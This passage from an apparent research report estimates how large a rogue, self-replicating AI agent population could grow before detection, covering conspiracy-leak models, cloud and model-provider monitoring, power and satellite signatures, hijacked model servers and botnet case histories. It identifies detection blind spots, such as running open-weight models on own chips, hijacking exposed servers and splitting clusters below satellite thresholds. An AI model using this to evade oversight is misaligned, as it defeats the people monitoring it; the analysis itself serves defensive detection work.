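| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 244,000 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

Grimes applied the lowest of the three figures to some popular conspiracy theories, to be generous to their believers. A faked moon landing that involved all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. A climate hoax among about 29,000 scientists would take 27 years to reach the same level. A conspiracy could have at most 1,257 members to keep the chance of exposure below 5% for ten years, and at most 125 to do so for a century.

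Small groups can therefore keep secrets for a very long time in this model. Ross calculates in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that a conspiracy of 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. The general rule that large conspiracies fail would matter little to a rogue AI population with a few human helpers.

#### The error and the correction

Grimes also modelled conspiracies that lose members over time, but got the mathematics wrong. In one example, 5,000 people shared a secret and their number halved every ten years. The calculated chance that the secret had come out rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that a cumulative chance can't fall, because a secret that has come out stays out.

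The formula had treated the latest, smallest membership as if it had applied all along. In March, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced tφ with the integral of φ over time, which adds up the risk at each moment. In the example, the chance of exposure now levels off at about 30%. For a one-off plot, the corrected chance of exposure within ten years passes 5% at 1,328 participants. The original had given a figure of around 650, without a time limit. Grimes said the conclusions stood, because the main results assumed constant numbers, and nmrqip agreed that those results were unaffected.

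The correction left another problem. Since φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1 per year, so even an infinitely large conspiracy would need three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the formula to weeks instead of years, and a plot involving about 887,000 drug-company employees reached 95% in 45 weeks. The yearly version would give about three years for the same plot, but a sound model's answer shouldn't depend on the unit of time. Making the detection rate proportional to size, as in the agent model, avoids the problem.

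#### Doubts about the leak rate

The estimates of p have drawn more serious criticism. They rest on only three cases, and the highest is 60 times the lowest. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls the numbers of people involved guesswork, since the PRISM figure counts the NSA's entire workforce. Grimes counted everybody on purpose, because a larger N gives a lower estimate of p, but counting everybody in the theories under test makes their exposure look more likely. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, suggests that a faked moon landing might have needed only a few hundred people who knew. If so, the short survival times are little evidence against it, because they assume far more people.

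All three cases are also secrets that came to light, which creates a selection effect. Secrets that nobody has exposed may have had more careful members or harsher punishments for talking, in which case leaving them out makes the estimate of p too high. Grimes acknowledges this but argues that the other choices were cautious enough to make up for it. Nobody can check that argument, because the number of successful secrets is unknown.

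The cases also may not measure leaks by conspirators. Hagen reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the conspiracies were outsiders who discovered them. Hagen partly defends Grimes, since all three of these people worked for or with the institutions concerned. The Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals. Ross doubts the assumption of independence because conspirators can threaten one another into silence, and someone who has kept a secret for years is more likely to go on keeping it.

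A leak doesn't always expose a secret. Ross gives the example of a drunken confession to a stranger in a bar, who probably wouldn't believe it. A plot also may not need to stay secret for long. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies succeed if they stay hidden until they achieve their goal. Similarly, a rogue AI population would only need to avoid detection until it reached the danger threshold, the level of resources at which it could cause catastrophic harm.

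Grimes's figures show that the median size at detection depends heavily on c. In the illustrative agent model, each agent adds about 3.7 percentage points a year to the detection rate. For the population that doubles every 10 days, replacing that with the leak rate from the FBI case would raise the median from 490 agents to about 72,000, and the PRISM rate would raise it to about 4.3 million. These are not forecasts, because Grimes's rates cover only insiders who give a secret away. They leave out the banks, cloud companies and network operators who might notice a population from outside.

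## Which computing resources are visible

Every copy of an agent runs on a chip that somebody owns. A rogue AI population could rent chips from a cloud company, run a dedicated cluster in its own building, or use other people's cloud accounts and servers without permission. Different outsiders could notice each of these, and how large the operation could grow before they noticed would also differ.

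| Resource | Who could notice | What they would see | When it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | The cloud company | Account details, payments, hours of use, data traffic | When spending is high for a new or little-known customer |
| A model run by a provider | The provider | The requests themselves, unless the customer has turned off logging | When the requests look suspicious, at almost any size |
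| Dedicated cluster | The power company, satellites, technicians | Power use and cooling equipment | From about 16 H100s if the power company looks, and from about 10 MW by satellite |
| Hijacked cloud account | The account's owner, the cloud company | Charges for machines nobody ordered | When the charges are large beside the usual bill |
| Hijacked model server | The server's owner | Unfamiliar requests, slower replies | When the owner checks the logs or can't get work done |

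The last column gives the point at which somebody could notice something odd, which may come well before anyone recognises it as rogue AI.

### Rented chips

A cloud company knows more about how much computing a customer uses than about what the customer uses it for. Its records cover the name on the account, the payment method, the network addresses the customer connects from, the machines rented and the amount of data going in and out. It doesn't normally look inside a rented machine, because customers keep private data and trade secrets there. An agent running an open-weight model on a rented chip would look much like a small software company doing the same thing.

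A hundred copies of a mid-sized model would need 200 H100s, which would cost about $370,000 to $580,000 a month at the prices Air and colleagues found. A new customer spending that much would probably have a contract and an account manager, who might expect to meet someone in person. But the number of chips alone would not stand out to a cloud company that also serves large AI developers.

Identity checks would be a bigger obstacle for an agent than usage records, but whether a customer faces one depends on the provider, the chips and the country. Some of the clearest legal requirements in late 2026 come from US export controls, which are meant to limit access to advanced chips by China and some other countries.

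The first of two new rules, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect in January. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security now considers applications to export AI chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions. Exporters must also give the bureau lists of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

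The second rule took effect on 19 November and covers data centres elsewhere. Advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some US-owned buyers. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by using the same chips over the internet.

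The November rule gives data centres a reason to find out who owns their large customers, which could help an investigation into a rogue population. But the rule's application depends on where a company has its headquarters and how much computing power it gets, not on whether a person is running the account.

Neither rule requires every cloud company to identify every customer, and universal checks are still mainly a proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and only two of them include customer checks by computing providers.

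### Model providers as a detection point

An agent can send requests over the internet to a company that runs a model, and pay for the tokens it uses, instead of running its own model. *Signals in the Noise*, which draws on 14 interviews with specialists in security, open-source investigation and AI, presents these companies as the best single place to look for rogue agents.

A cybersecurity director told the researchers that the most capable models need at least eight to 16 chips to run. Those with a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the model, need 72 or more. Few companies can run such models for the public, so an agent that relies on such a model must send every step of its reasoning to one of a few known groups of computers. The director called watching that traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

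A network operator can see that a machine keeps contacting a model provider and how much data it sends, but encryption hides the content. The provider can read the requests, which would often show what an agent was trying to do. But the provider's records can be incomplete, because some providers let business customers turn off logging of inputs and outputs, and will delete stored records on request.

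The amount of traffic alone doesn't reveal much. According to *Signals in the Noise*, a highly active agent might produce more than 5 million tokens a day, costing around $75. A thousand such agents would spend about $27 million a year. That is a lot for an unknown customer, but software companies with many legitimate agents also have large bills. The researchers accept that ordinary use of these services is now so common that only unusual scale or timing stands out.

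One of the security engineers interviewed was also doubtful about automatic alarms for abnormal behaviour on servers and browsers, saying "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written lists of known attack patterns had worked better. Nobody has such a list for rogue AI populations, and telling a rogue agent from a legitimate one by its behaviour is a separate problem.

The argument is still strong for agents that depend on a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. The provider could notice those agents and cut them off. If a whole population relied on one provider, a single decision by that provider could stop every agent, much as OpenAI could stop the agents in the Hugging Face break-in by shutting down its own models.

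An agent that has an open-weight model and a suitable chip can reason without sending requests or payments to a model company. According to *Signals in the Noise*, such an agent's reasoning leaves almost no traces that outsiders can see. If the agent deals with people, their reports may be the only sign of it that outsiders get.

Several interviewees were not very worried about this. A software engineer said models running on consumer hardware costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart", and expected rising hardware prices to push capable AI further towards the large cloud companies.

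But a rogue population wouldn't have to use consumer hardware. Guan and colleagues' worm needed a single A100, and even the eight to 16 chips in the director's estimate would fill only one or two servers, which many universities and companies own. A population therefore wouldn't need to go through a handful of providers to get the hardware for a capable model.

Running its own model does force a population to find data-centre chips. If it rents them, the cloud company replaces the model provider as the observer, and it sees an account and a busy chip rather than the text of every request. The strength of the inference argument depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If the gap is small, a population gives up little by running its own model, and defenders lose their best way to observe it.

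### Power use of dedicated clusters

A population that ran its own cluster would avoid monitoring by a cloud company, but it would still have an electricity supplier. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, worked out what that supplier could detect. The study is about people who secretly train AI models in defiance of a treaty, but its power figures apply equally to chips controlled by a rogue AI.

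The smallest cluster in the study has 16 H100s, because one proposed treaty would require registration for anything larger. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but the rest of the server brings the draw to about 1 kW per chip. Cooling adds between 30% and 110%. Parshall uses 60%, which gives about 26 kW in total, or as much power as about 20 average US homes at 1.2 kW each. The cluster could run eight copies of a mid-sized model on two chips each.

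A load like that would be hard to miss in a house. It would use at least half the capacity of the transformer that supplies the house and its neighbours, and it would probably need a second air-conditioning unit running all year.

Commercial buildings are harder to sort, since about 943,000 of the 5.9 million in the United States average more than 25 kW. Parshall separates them by load factor, which is average power use divided by peak use. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of around 0.5, compared with close to 1 for chips that run around the clock.

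In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a computer model of the US building stock, about eight out of 492,000 such buildings did. The sample's rate would mean about 3,700 buildings nationally, far more than the model's eight, but inspectors could visit either number. Both estimates cover only buildings with at least about twice the load of the 16-chip cluster, so they don't show how many ordinary buildings resemble the smallest clusters.

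A steady electrical load isn't proof of secret computing, because many ordinary buildings contain data centres. A 2018 government survey estimated that 116,000 US commercial buildings had a room used as one.

Parshall also tested whether instruments further up the grid could detect the regular pattern in a training job's power use on a line shared by many customers. They sometimes could, but even one false alarm a day per line would add up to about 6 million a month across the roughly 200,000 such lines in the United States.

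Finding computers that share a larger site's meter would require physical inspections. The whole study assumes monitoring that is not in place today.

#### What power companies have found

Power companies have found many hidden loads of this size or smaller, mostly cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines. Parshall gives most of the details in AI-written appendices, but these cite utilities, regulators and news reports.

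Sacramento's public utility gave police lists of customers whose power use was high enough to suggest cannabis growing, and did so 90 times. According to court filings in a lawsuit against the utility, it lowered its threshold from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 kWh in 2023. A customer using 2,800 kWh a month draws about 3.8 kW on average, a seventh of what 16 H100s would draw.

British Columbia ran a much larger campaign. Cannabis growers there were stealing about 500 GWh a year in 2006 and 850 GWh a few years later. Parshall used police records to estimate that each site had 20 to 32 kW of lighting. That implies 3,000 to 4,800 sites, or perhaps 1,200 to 1,700 if ventilation and cooling used as much power as they do on US farms. The utility, BC Hydro, recorded only 430 to 594 thefts a year between 2006 and 2010, perhaps a tenth of the sites that were stealing.

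BC Hydro then installed smart meters and began comparing the power entering each line with the power it billed to customers on that line. It reported that theft fell by more than 80%, though an opposition politician disputed its figures. The smart meters probably caused most of the drop, because theft had been falling since 2012 and the line-by-line comparison began only in 2015.

At its peak, electricity theft from BC Hydro averaged about 97 MW. That would run about 60,000 H100s, at 26 kW for every 16 chips. If the theft were cut by 80%, the remaining power would still run about 12,000 H100s, spread over hundreds of sites. BC Hydro had a strong reason to look for the theft, which was costing it about C$105 million a year.

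In Chelan County, Washington, a utility watched for long spikes in household electricity use, among other signs. By March 2018 it had found 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency mines and shut down 19. Finding such a mine usually takes several weeks to several months, according to a Russian trade publication that Parshall cites.

Sometimes people, rather than software, find these loads. When five British suppliers counted their leads on electricity theft in 2013, only 8% came from data analysis. Meter readers provided 26%, meter operators 21%, and tip-offs, police and other sources 24%.

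Nearly all of these cases involved theft, or a business running on a household account, so the power company was losing money. A cluster that paid its bills on a commercial meter would not give the company that reason to investigate. The methods work, but power companies would have to be required to use them on paying customers.

### What satellites and chip records show

Large clusters are visible from above because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compared data centres of several sizes with ordinary buildings. The table combines their descriptions with power figures based on Parshall's estimate of about 1.6 kW per chip, including cooling.

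| H100s at one site | Power at the meter | What it looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 kW | An ordinary building with a steady load |
| 100 | 160 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1.6 MW | A building with chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10,000 | 16 MW | A fairly small building with very large chillers or rows of cooling towers |
| 20,000 | 32 MW | At least 5,000 square metres of chips and cooling, using as much power as 26,000 homes |

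A cooling tower on a small building is a useful clue that the building may house a data centre. The chips in a 10,000-H100 data centre fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10 MW or more. One automatic classifier found every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They assume 10 MW would power 10,000 H100s, but with Parshall's allowance for cooling it would power about 6,000.

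Either number is large for a rogue population. A thousand copies of a mid-sized model would need 2,000 H100s, and a building that held all of them would draw about 3.2 MW. Copies that only do inference don't need to be in the same building, so satellites could miss a population with many times the computing power of the largest single cluster they would miss.

Satellites would be more useful against a population trying to train a powerful successor. Parshall's 20,000 H100s would need two years to do 10²⁷ operations, more than 25 times the computation Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. But developers are learning to divide training among many smaller sites, which prompted the study and would make satellites less useful here too.

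Sales records offer another way to look for missing clusters. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. The 2,000 chips in the example above would be 0.2% of that million.

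People may be a better source of evidence than satellites or sales records. A rogue AI with a dedicated cluster would need people to install and repair the chips. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need a technician about once a year, and electricians, internet installers and building staff might also notice unusual equipment. Renting chips would not create these witnesses.

### Hijacked accounts and model servers

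When computing power is stolen, the victim has to notice the theft. In 2021, officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu searched for cryptocurrency mining and found it at 4,502 internet addresses. About 21% of these belonged to public bodies, universities and companies whose machines had been hijacked. These organisations were paying for the electricity, but the officials found the mining from network traffic, as Parshall recounts.

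The traffic was easy to search because miners usually connect to a pool, a shared service that combines their work, so many hidden machines were contacting a few known addresses. Model providers would play the same role in the argument from *Signals in the Noise*, but agents with their own copies of an open-weight model would have no equivalent of a pool.

#### When the victim gets a bill

Someone who takes over a cloud account can rent machines in its owner's name. How soon the owner notices depends on the usual bill and how often anyone checks it. Renting two H100s adds about $120 to $190 a day. If a small firm normally spends $500 a month, this would double its bill within five days. For a company that spends $1 million a month, it would add less than 1%.

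Cloud companies let customers set spending alerts, which can cut the delay in noticing unauthorized use to a day or so. Without an alert, the owner may find out only when the monthly bill arrives. That is a long time for a fast-growing population, but anyone who reads their bills will notice within about a month, and the cloud company can then remove the machines at once.

#### When there is no bill

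A company that runs a model on its own server doesn't pay for each request, so a stranger using the model causes no new charge. The owner might notice slower replies or a chip that is busy at night, but some owners may never find out. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse exposed Ollama servers to power autonomous hacking tools* points out that many security teams watch their cloud AI bills but may not watch requests to their own model servers as closely.

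Nobody knows how much computing power is exposed in this way. The security company Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 publicly reachable servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. Sysdig says a Cisco survey supports this finding, but VPNCentral gives Cisco's total as just over 1,100 servers, about a fifth of which had models that outsiders could use. The two counts differ by more than a hundredfold, though the surveys may have used different dates and methods. Many of the machines are probably ordinary computers running small models, so even an accurate count would not give their total computing power in H100-equivalents.

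Attackers find these servers quickly. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a researcher who set up a decoy model server and saw the first probing requests within an hour. The decoy received more than 113,000 requests in the following month, 23% of them aimed at finding or exploiting AI systems. In the last week, attackers actively tried to hijack the model 175 times. Techzine also reports that attacks begin within hours of a server appearing in public internet scans.

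Decoy servers help defenders more as the population grows. If 1% of exposed servers were decoys, agents that tried 100 servers at random would have a 63% chance of reaching at least one decoy. Defenders would still have to pick out the agents' requests from many thousands of others.

#### The agent that Symantec caught

Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reported in October that researchers at the security company Symantec had set up a decoy AI service, which received over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Among these requests, the researchers picked out an agent that searched the internet for exposed model servers and used them for its own reasoning.

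The agent's operators had designed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It had about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning for targets, stealing passwords and databases, and managing botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices. The decoy did not run any of the tools, so the case shows what the operators wanted the agent to do but not how well it could do it.

The agent worked for criminals, so it was not a rogue AI population, but it had solved one problem such a population would face. The owners of the hijacked servers paid for its computing power. Using these servers also protected the operators from losing their accounts with a model provider. It would undermine customer checks too, since the only identity on record would be the victim's.

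Borrowing a model can expose an agent because the agent has to send the model all the information needed for the task, including the agent's goals and a description of its tools. Symantec captured the full set of instructions this way during the summer. Any owner who logged and read the requests could do the same, and would learn far more than a cloud company could from a rented chip.

Reading the requests can also help separate agents from people. Zenity, another security company, recorded strangers using its decoy model servers in the spring of 2026. In one case, repeated commands to try again suggested a person was steering the attack as it happened.

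Sometimes the agents run on the victim's machines. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who had about a dozen AI agents working inside a customer's network in May, each on its own virtual machine. The agents wrote malware, tested it against security products, and produced nearly 80 modules. They worked through a commercial coding assistant, so a model provider was probably handling their requests, but Sophos found them from within the victim's network.

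## Botnet sizes at discovery and takedown

Botnets are the closest evidence we have of how large a hidden population of machines can grow before anyone notices. Criminals and spies have built them for more than twenty years, and defenders have found, counted and shut down many of them. The comparison with rogue AI is limited because the counts are rough and most hijacked devices are far too weak to run a capable AI model.

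### How defenders find botnets

Attack traffic is often the first clue that a botnet exists. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, thousands of hijacked devices send a website or server so much traffic that it stops working. The victim notices at once and can log the devices' addresses. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports that one minute of attack traffic from Mirai, a 2016 botnet of cameras, video recorders and home routers, came from about 158,800 addresses.

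Spreading can be just as noisy. Devices infected with Mirai looked for new victims by trying internet addresses at random, and some of those addresses belonged to a network telescope, a large block of addresses where researchers record whatever arrives. Mirai's probes were easy to identify because a number in each probe that is normally random always matched the destination address. The telescope received 116.2 billion such probes in seven months, compared with about 86 expected by chance.

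Researchers also set up decoys that look like poorly protected devices and wait for a botnet to infect them. Researchers studying Mirai collected 141 versions of its malware this way in under four months. The malware contains the addresses of the control servers, which send orders to infected devices. Akamai, an internet services company, used these addresses to pose as an infected device and collected 64,000 attack commands.

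The fullest counts come from taking over a control server's domain name, so that infected devices connect to the researchers instead. Defenders did this to Conficker, a worm that spread through Windows computers from 2008. Its infected machines tried 250 new domain names a day, and a group of companies and researchers had to register or block all of them (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*). A later version raised the number to 50,000.

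Botnets that don't attack anyone take more deliberate searching to find. Telekom Security's *From Infected Zyxel to Exposed C2* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a small amount of login activity. The investigators examined one infected device with the customer's permission and eventually found the operator's working files.

### Why counts differ

Researchers usually estimate a botnet's size by counting internet addresses, because they can't see the devices behind them. Internet providers often give a customer a new address, so one device can be counted many times. Several devices can also be counted as one if they share a connection. Conficker's control domains received visits from 223 million addresses in 2009, but eWeek's *Botnet Sizes Exaggerated to Gain More Funding for Defenses* puts the most common estimates of its size at 7 to 9 million machines.

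Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, worked out a correction. If each address lasts d days and researchers watch for T days, the average device appears under about

1 + T/d

addresses. A device that gets a new address every day therefore appears under about eight in a week. Dividing the number of addresses by this figure gives an estimate of the number of devices. The team does this separately for each network, because providers change addresses at different intervals.

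SecurityWeek reported that researchers saw about 12 million addresses a week from Kimwolf, a botnet of TV boxes, but estimated that it had infected just over 2 million devices. The correction can reconcile these figures. The formula gives the same ratio, about six addresses per device, if addresses lasted about 1.4 days on average.

Address changes mostly distort counts over longer periods, so *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) prefers daily counts. But Böck and colleagues cite a study in which daily counts overstated the size of the Torpig botnet by 36.5%. Counts over very short periods understate a botnet's size because they miss devices that are switched off at the time. Some botnets give each device an identifying number, but *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) notes that two devices in the Mozi botnet could have the same number.

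Different observers may also see different parts of a botnet. On a single day, counts of Flashback, a botnet of Apple computers, ranged from just over half a million to a million. Later, one security firm reported tens of thousands while another still found 700,000, according to Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements*. A 2011 report by the EU's network security agency, covered in the eWeek article, also found strong incentives to exaggerate botnet sizes.

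A botnet's lifetime total can be far larger than its size on any one day. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Sality infected more than 11 million devices. *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (Markovic, 2026) gives a figure of just over 15,000, which is probably the number still infected near the end.

### Nine botnets compared

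Several of the botnets in the table below did little to draw attention. Flax Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, used its botnet to spy on governments, universities and critical infrastructure. Information Security Buzz reports that defenders identified the botnet in July 2023, 14 months before the FBI disrupted it. Bigpanzi, a criminal group that infected TV boxes, left traces going back to 2016, but nobody reported on it until 2023, according to a conference talk by Turing (2025).

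XCPE and BadBox 2.0 consisted largely of TV boxes and similar devices that carried malware when their owners bought them. XCPE's operators made money partly through residential proxies, services that send customers' traffic through other people's home connections so that it seems to come from those homes. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reports that Google and its partners took XCPE down in November 2026 and expected the operation to cut off more than 10 million other infected devices.

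| Botnet | Size when first reported | Peak size | Size at takedown | Months from report to takedown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | 115,000 scanning in one hour (2008) | 7–9 million | Unknown | About 3 |
| Mirai | 200,000–300,000 (2016) | 600,000 | No single takedown; 100,000 after six months | – |
| Sality | Unknown | Unknown; 11 million over its lifetime | About 15,000 | Over 100, counting from the start of police work in 2017 |
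| Flax Typhoon's botnet | Unknown (2023) | Unknown | Over 200,000 | 14 |
| Bigpanzi's botnets | 170,000 (2023) | 1.7 million | No takedown by 2025 | – |
| BadBox 2.0 | 1 million (2025) | Over 10 million | 1 million when partly disrupted | 0 |
| Aisuru | Unknown in 2024; 300,000 a year later | 500,000 | Part of 3 million across four botnets | 19 |
| Kimwolf | 1.8 million (2025) | Over 2 million | Part of the same 3 million | 3 |
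| XCPE | 1.3 million (2026) | Unknown | 1.3 million | 0 |

Conficker's first figure comes from CAIDA, an internet research group whose network telescope recorded the worm's first day. Bigpanzi's figures are for the smallest and largest of its botnets. A zero means defenders announced the botnet and acted against it at about the same time, so the public record doesn't show how long they had known about it.

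All the first estimates in the table are above 100,000 devices, but a first estimate can miss many devices. Google and other companies knew of about a million devices in BadBox 2.0 when they partly disrupted it in early 2025. By July, Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put the number above 10 million, though some of the difference may be new infections. SecurityWeek explains that complete disruption was impossible because the malware got into devices before they reached their owners.

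The time from report to takedown has no obvious relationship to size. Kimwolf lasted about three months after the first public report, while Flax Typhoon's botnet, perhaps a tenth as large, lasted more than a year after defenders identified it.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

In August 2024, the Chinese security company XLab saw a large DDoS attack on Steam and Perfect World, two services that distributed the new video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. The attackers, who called their botnet Aisuru, hit hundreds of servers in 13 regions during each region's peak playing hours. APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025), a post by the XLab team, reports that the operators stopped in September after XLab exposed them, then returned with new versions in October and November.

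Aisuru began setting records in 2025. In May, it hit the website of cybercrime journalist Brian Krebs with an attack of 6.3 terabits per second, apparently as a test. A leaked picture of the botnet's control panel listed over 300,000 active devices, and XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* gives about the same number. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* later estimated 500,000 devices, twice as many as four weeks earlier, and a peak attack of 29.7 terabits per second. That attack lasted 69 seconds, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*.

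Krebs on Security reported that by late October 2025 the operators had moved towards a quieter business, renting out hundreds of thousands of devices as residential proxies. The same month, Aisuru helped launch a related botnet, Kimwolf, which spread through a weakness in the proxy services. Kimwolf could reach devices inside home networks, which routers normally shield from the internet.

XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports that another security group sent the company a copy of the new malware on 24 October. Kimwolf's control domain was already the second most requested in Cloudflare's public ranking, and a week later it overtook Google. So many devices were contacting the domain that the botnet had become highly visible, although Cloudflare's chief executive thought the operators were pushing up the ranking on purpose.

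Kimwolf mostly relayed traffic, but it issued 1.7 billion attack commands over three days in November. XLab suspected that the operators were showing off. US prosecutors later attributed only about 25,000 attack commands to Kimwolf, so the two figures must measure different things. The Mirai researchers had a similar problem with repeated commands, and merged them to reduce 64,000 recorded commands to 15,194 attacks.

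At the start of December, XLab took over one of Kimwolf's control domains and could count the devices that contacted it. It saw 1.36 million addresses on 3 December and 1.83 million on 4 December, when many devices tried XLab's domain because someone else had taken down other control servers. XLab's count later fell to about 200,000 a day because the operators had moved devices to new servers, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the botnet had shrunk.

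Benjamin Brundage, a student who founded the security company Synthient, worked out how Kimwolf was spreading. He watched it recover from almost nothing to two million devices within days of one takedown. On 17 December he warned 11 proxy providers about the weakness that let it spread, and on 2 January 2026 he made the weakness public. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Kimwolf then had more than two million devices, about two-thirds of them TV boxes with no security.

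The disclosure led dozens of proxy providers to fix their networks, which helped break Kimwolf into smaller, more manageable pieces. Google also disrupted IPIDEA, the proxy network through which Kimwolf had spread, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Google disrupts IPIDEA's global hijacked device network* (2026). But other botnets copied Kimwolf's method and competed for the same devices, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March.

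On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized domains and servers in a joint operation against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Police in Canada and Germany also targeted the suspected operators. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* put the four botnets' combined size at more than three million devices. Akamai, which helped with the operation, estimated one to four million for Aisuru and Kimwolf alone. In May, Canadian police arrested an Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf.

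The takedown came 19 months after Aisuru was first sighted, and by then the four botnets had issued more than 300,000 attack commands. For much of that time, investigators disagreed about who ran them. XLab concluded that one group ran both Aisuru and Kimwolf, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, agreed. But in January, Krebs on Security thought that a different group was running Aisuru.

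### Whether size or behaviour gives a botnet away

A botnet's behavior seems to predict its discovery better than its size does. XLab noticed Aisuru because of an attack, when nobody had published an estimate of its size. Mirai scanned the whole internet for victims, and the first public report came within a month of its launch. Bigpanzi ran for about seven years before it was discovered, and none of the 64 antivirus scanners that checked one of its malware samples in 2021 detected it.

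How a botnet spreads also affects how easily it is detected. Conficker's operators had hardly used it when it alarmed the security industry, but its infected machines were visible because they scanned the internet for others to infect. Malware preinstalled on a new TV box doesn't need to scan, so a network telescope, which monitors traffic to unused IP addresses, won't pick it up.

Kimwolf is a partial exception, because its size helped reveal it. Its control domain was already near the top of Cloudflare's ranking when XLab obtained the malware, before the burst of attacks in November. A botnet with fewer devices, or ones that checked in less often, would have drawn less attention. Sality's infected machines passed messages to one another instead of depending on a central server, which didn't keep the botnet secret but did make it harder to shut down.

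Many botnet operators deliberately attract attention to show customers what they can rent. Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, told CyberScoop that a DDoS attack is often "just advertising for the size of an operator's botnet". A rogue AI population would have no obvious reason to advertise its size, although it could attract attention by stealing money or attacking other systems.

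#### The botnets nobody has found

The comparison between quiet and noisy botnets has a selection effect, because botnets get into the record by being noisy or very large, and small, quiet ones may never be found. Nearly all the quiet botnets in the table are large, but the typical quiet botnet could be much smaller if many small ones remain undiscovered. The table may therefore give the false impression that staying quiet allows a botnet to grow.

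The missing cases also make discovery look faster than it is. Suppose there are 100 noisy botnets and 100 quiet ones, and defenders find 90 of the noisy ones within a year but only 20 of the quiet ones. Noisy botnets would then make up 82% of the discoveries, and an average of those discoveries would be a poor guide to the 80 quiet botnets still running. Nobody knows the real proportions, so we can't use the record to estimate a typical size at discovery for botnets in general.

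The Mirai botnet gives a rough sense of how little each device adds to the risk of detection. Mirai reached 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, and the first known public report came 30 days after its launch. If it didn't shrink in between, it had run for at least 1.9 million device-days by then. In the illustrative model of AI agents, detection became more likely than not after 6,900 agent-days. A Mirai device therefore probably added a few hundred times less risk per day than an agent does in the model. This is only one case, and somebody may have noticed Mirai earlier without publishing. A hijacked camera also does much less than an agent that has to earn money and deal with people.

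### Running a model on hijacked devices

A botnet's size is a poor guide to how much AI it could run. Antonakakis and colleagues describe Mirai's devices as some of the least powerful on the internet. Most of them scanned at under 250 bytes a second, about 6,000 times slower than machines infected by SQL Slammer, an earlier worm. A cheap TV box can do perhaps 50 billion operations a second, while an H100 GPU can do about 10¹⁵. Three million TV boxes would therefore have about as much raw computing power as 150 H100s, but most of it couldn't be used to run a large model.

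Memory is the main obstacle. A model's weights take up

number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 bytes.

Models normally use 16 bits per weight, but people often compress them to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. Even at 4 bits, Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's experiment, needs 13.5 GB for its weights alone. XLab's main Kimwolf sample was a 32-bit program, which can use at most about 4 GB of memory at a time, and many cheap TV boxes have only 1 or 2 GB.

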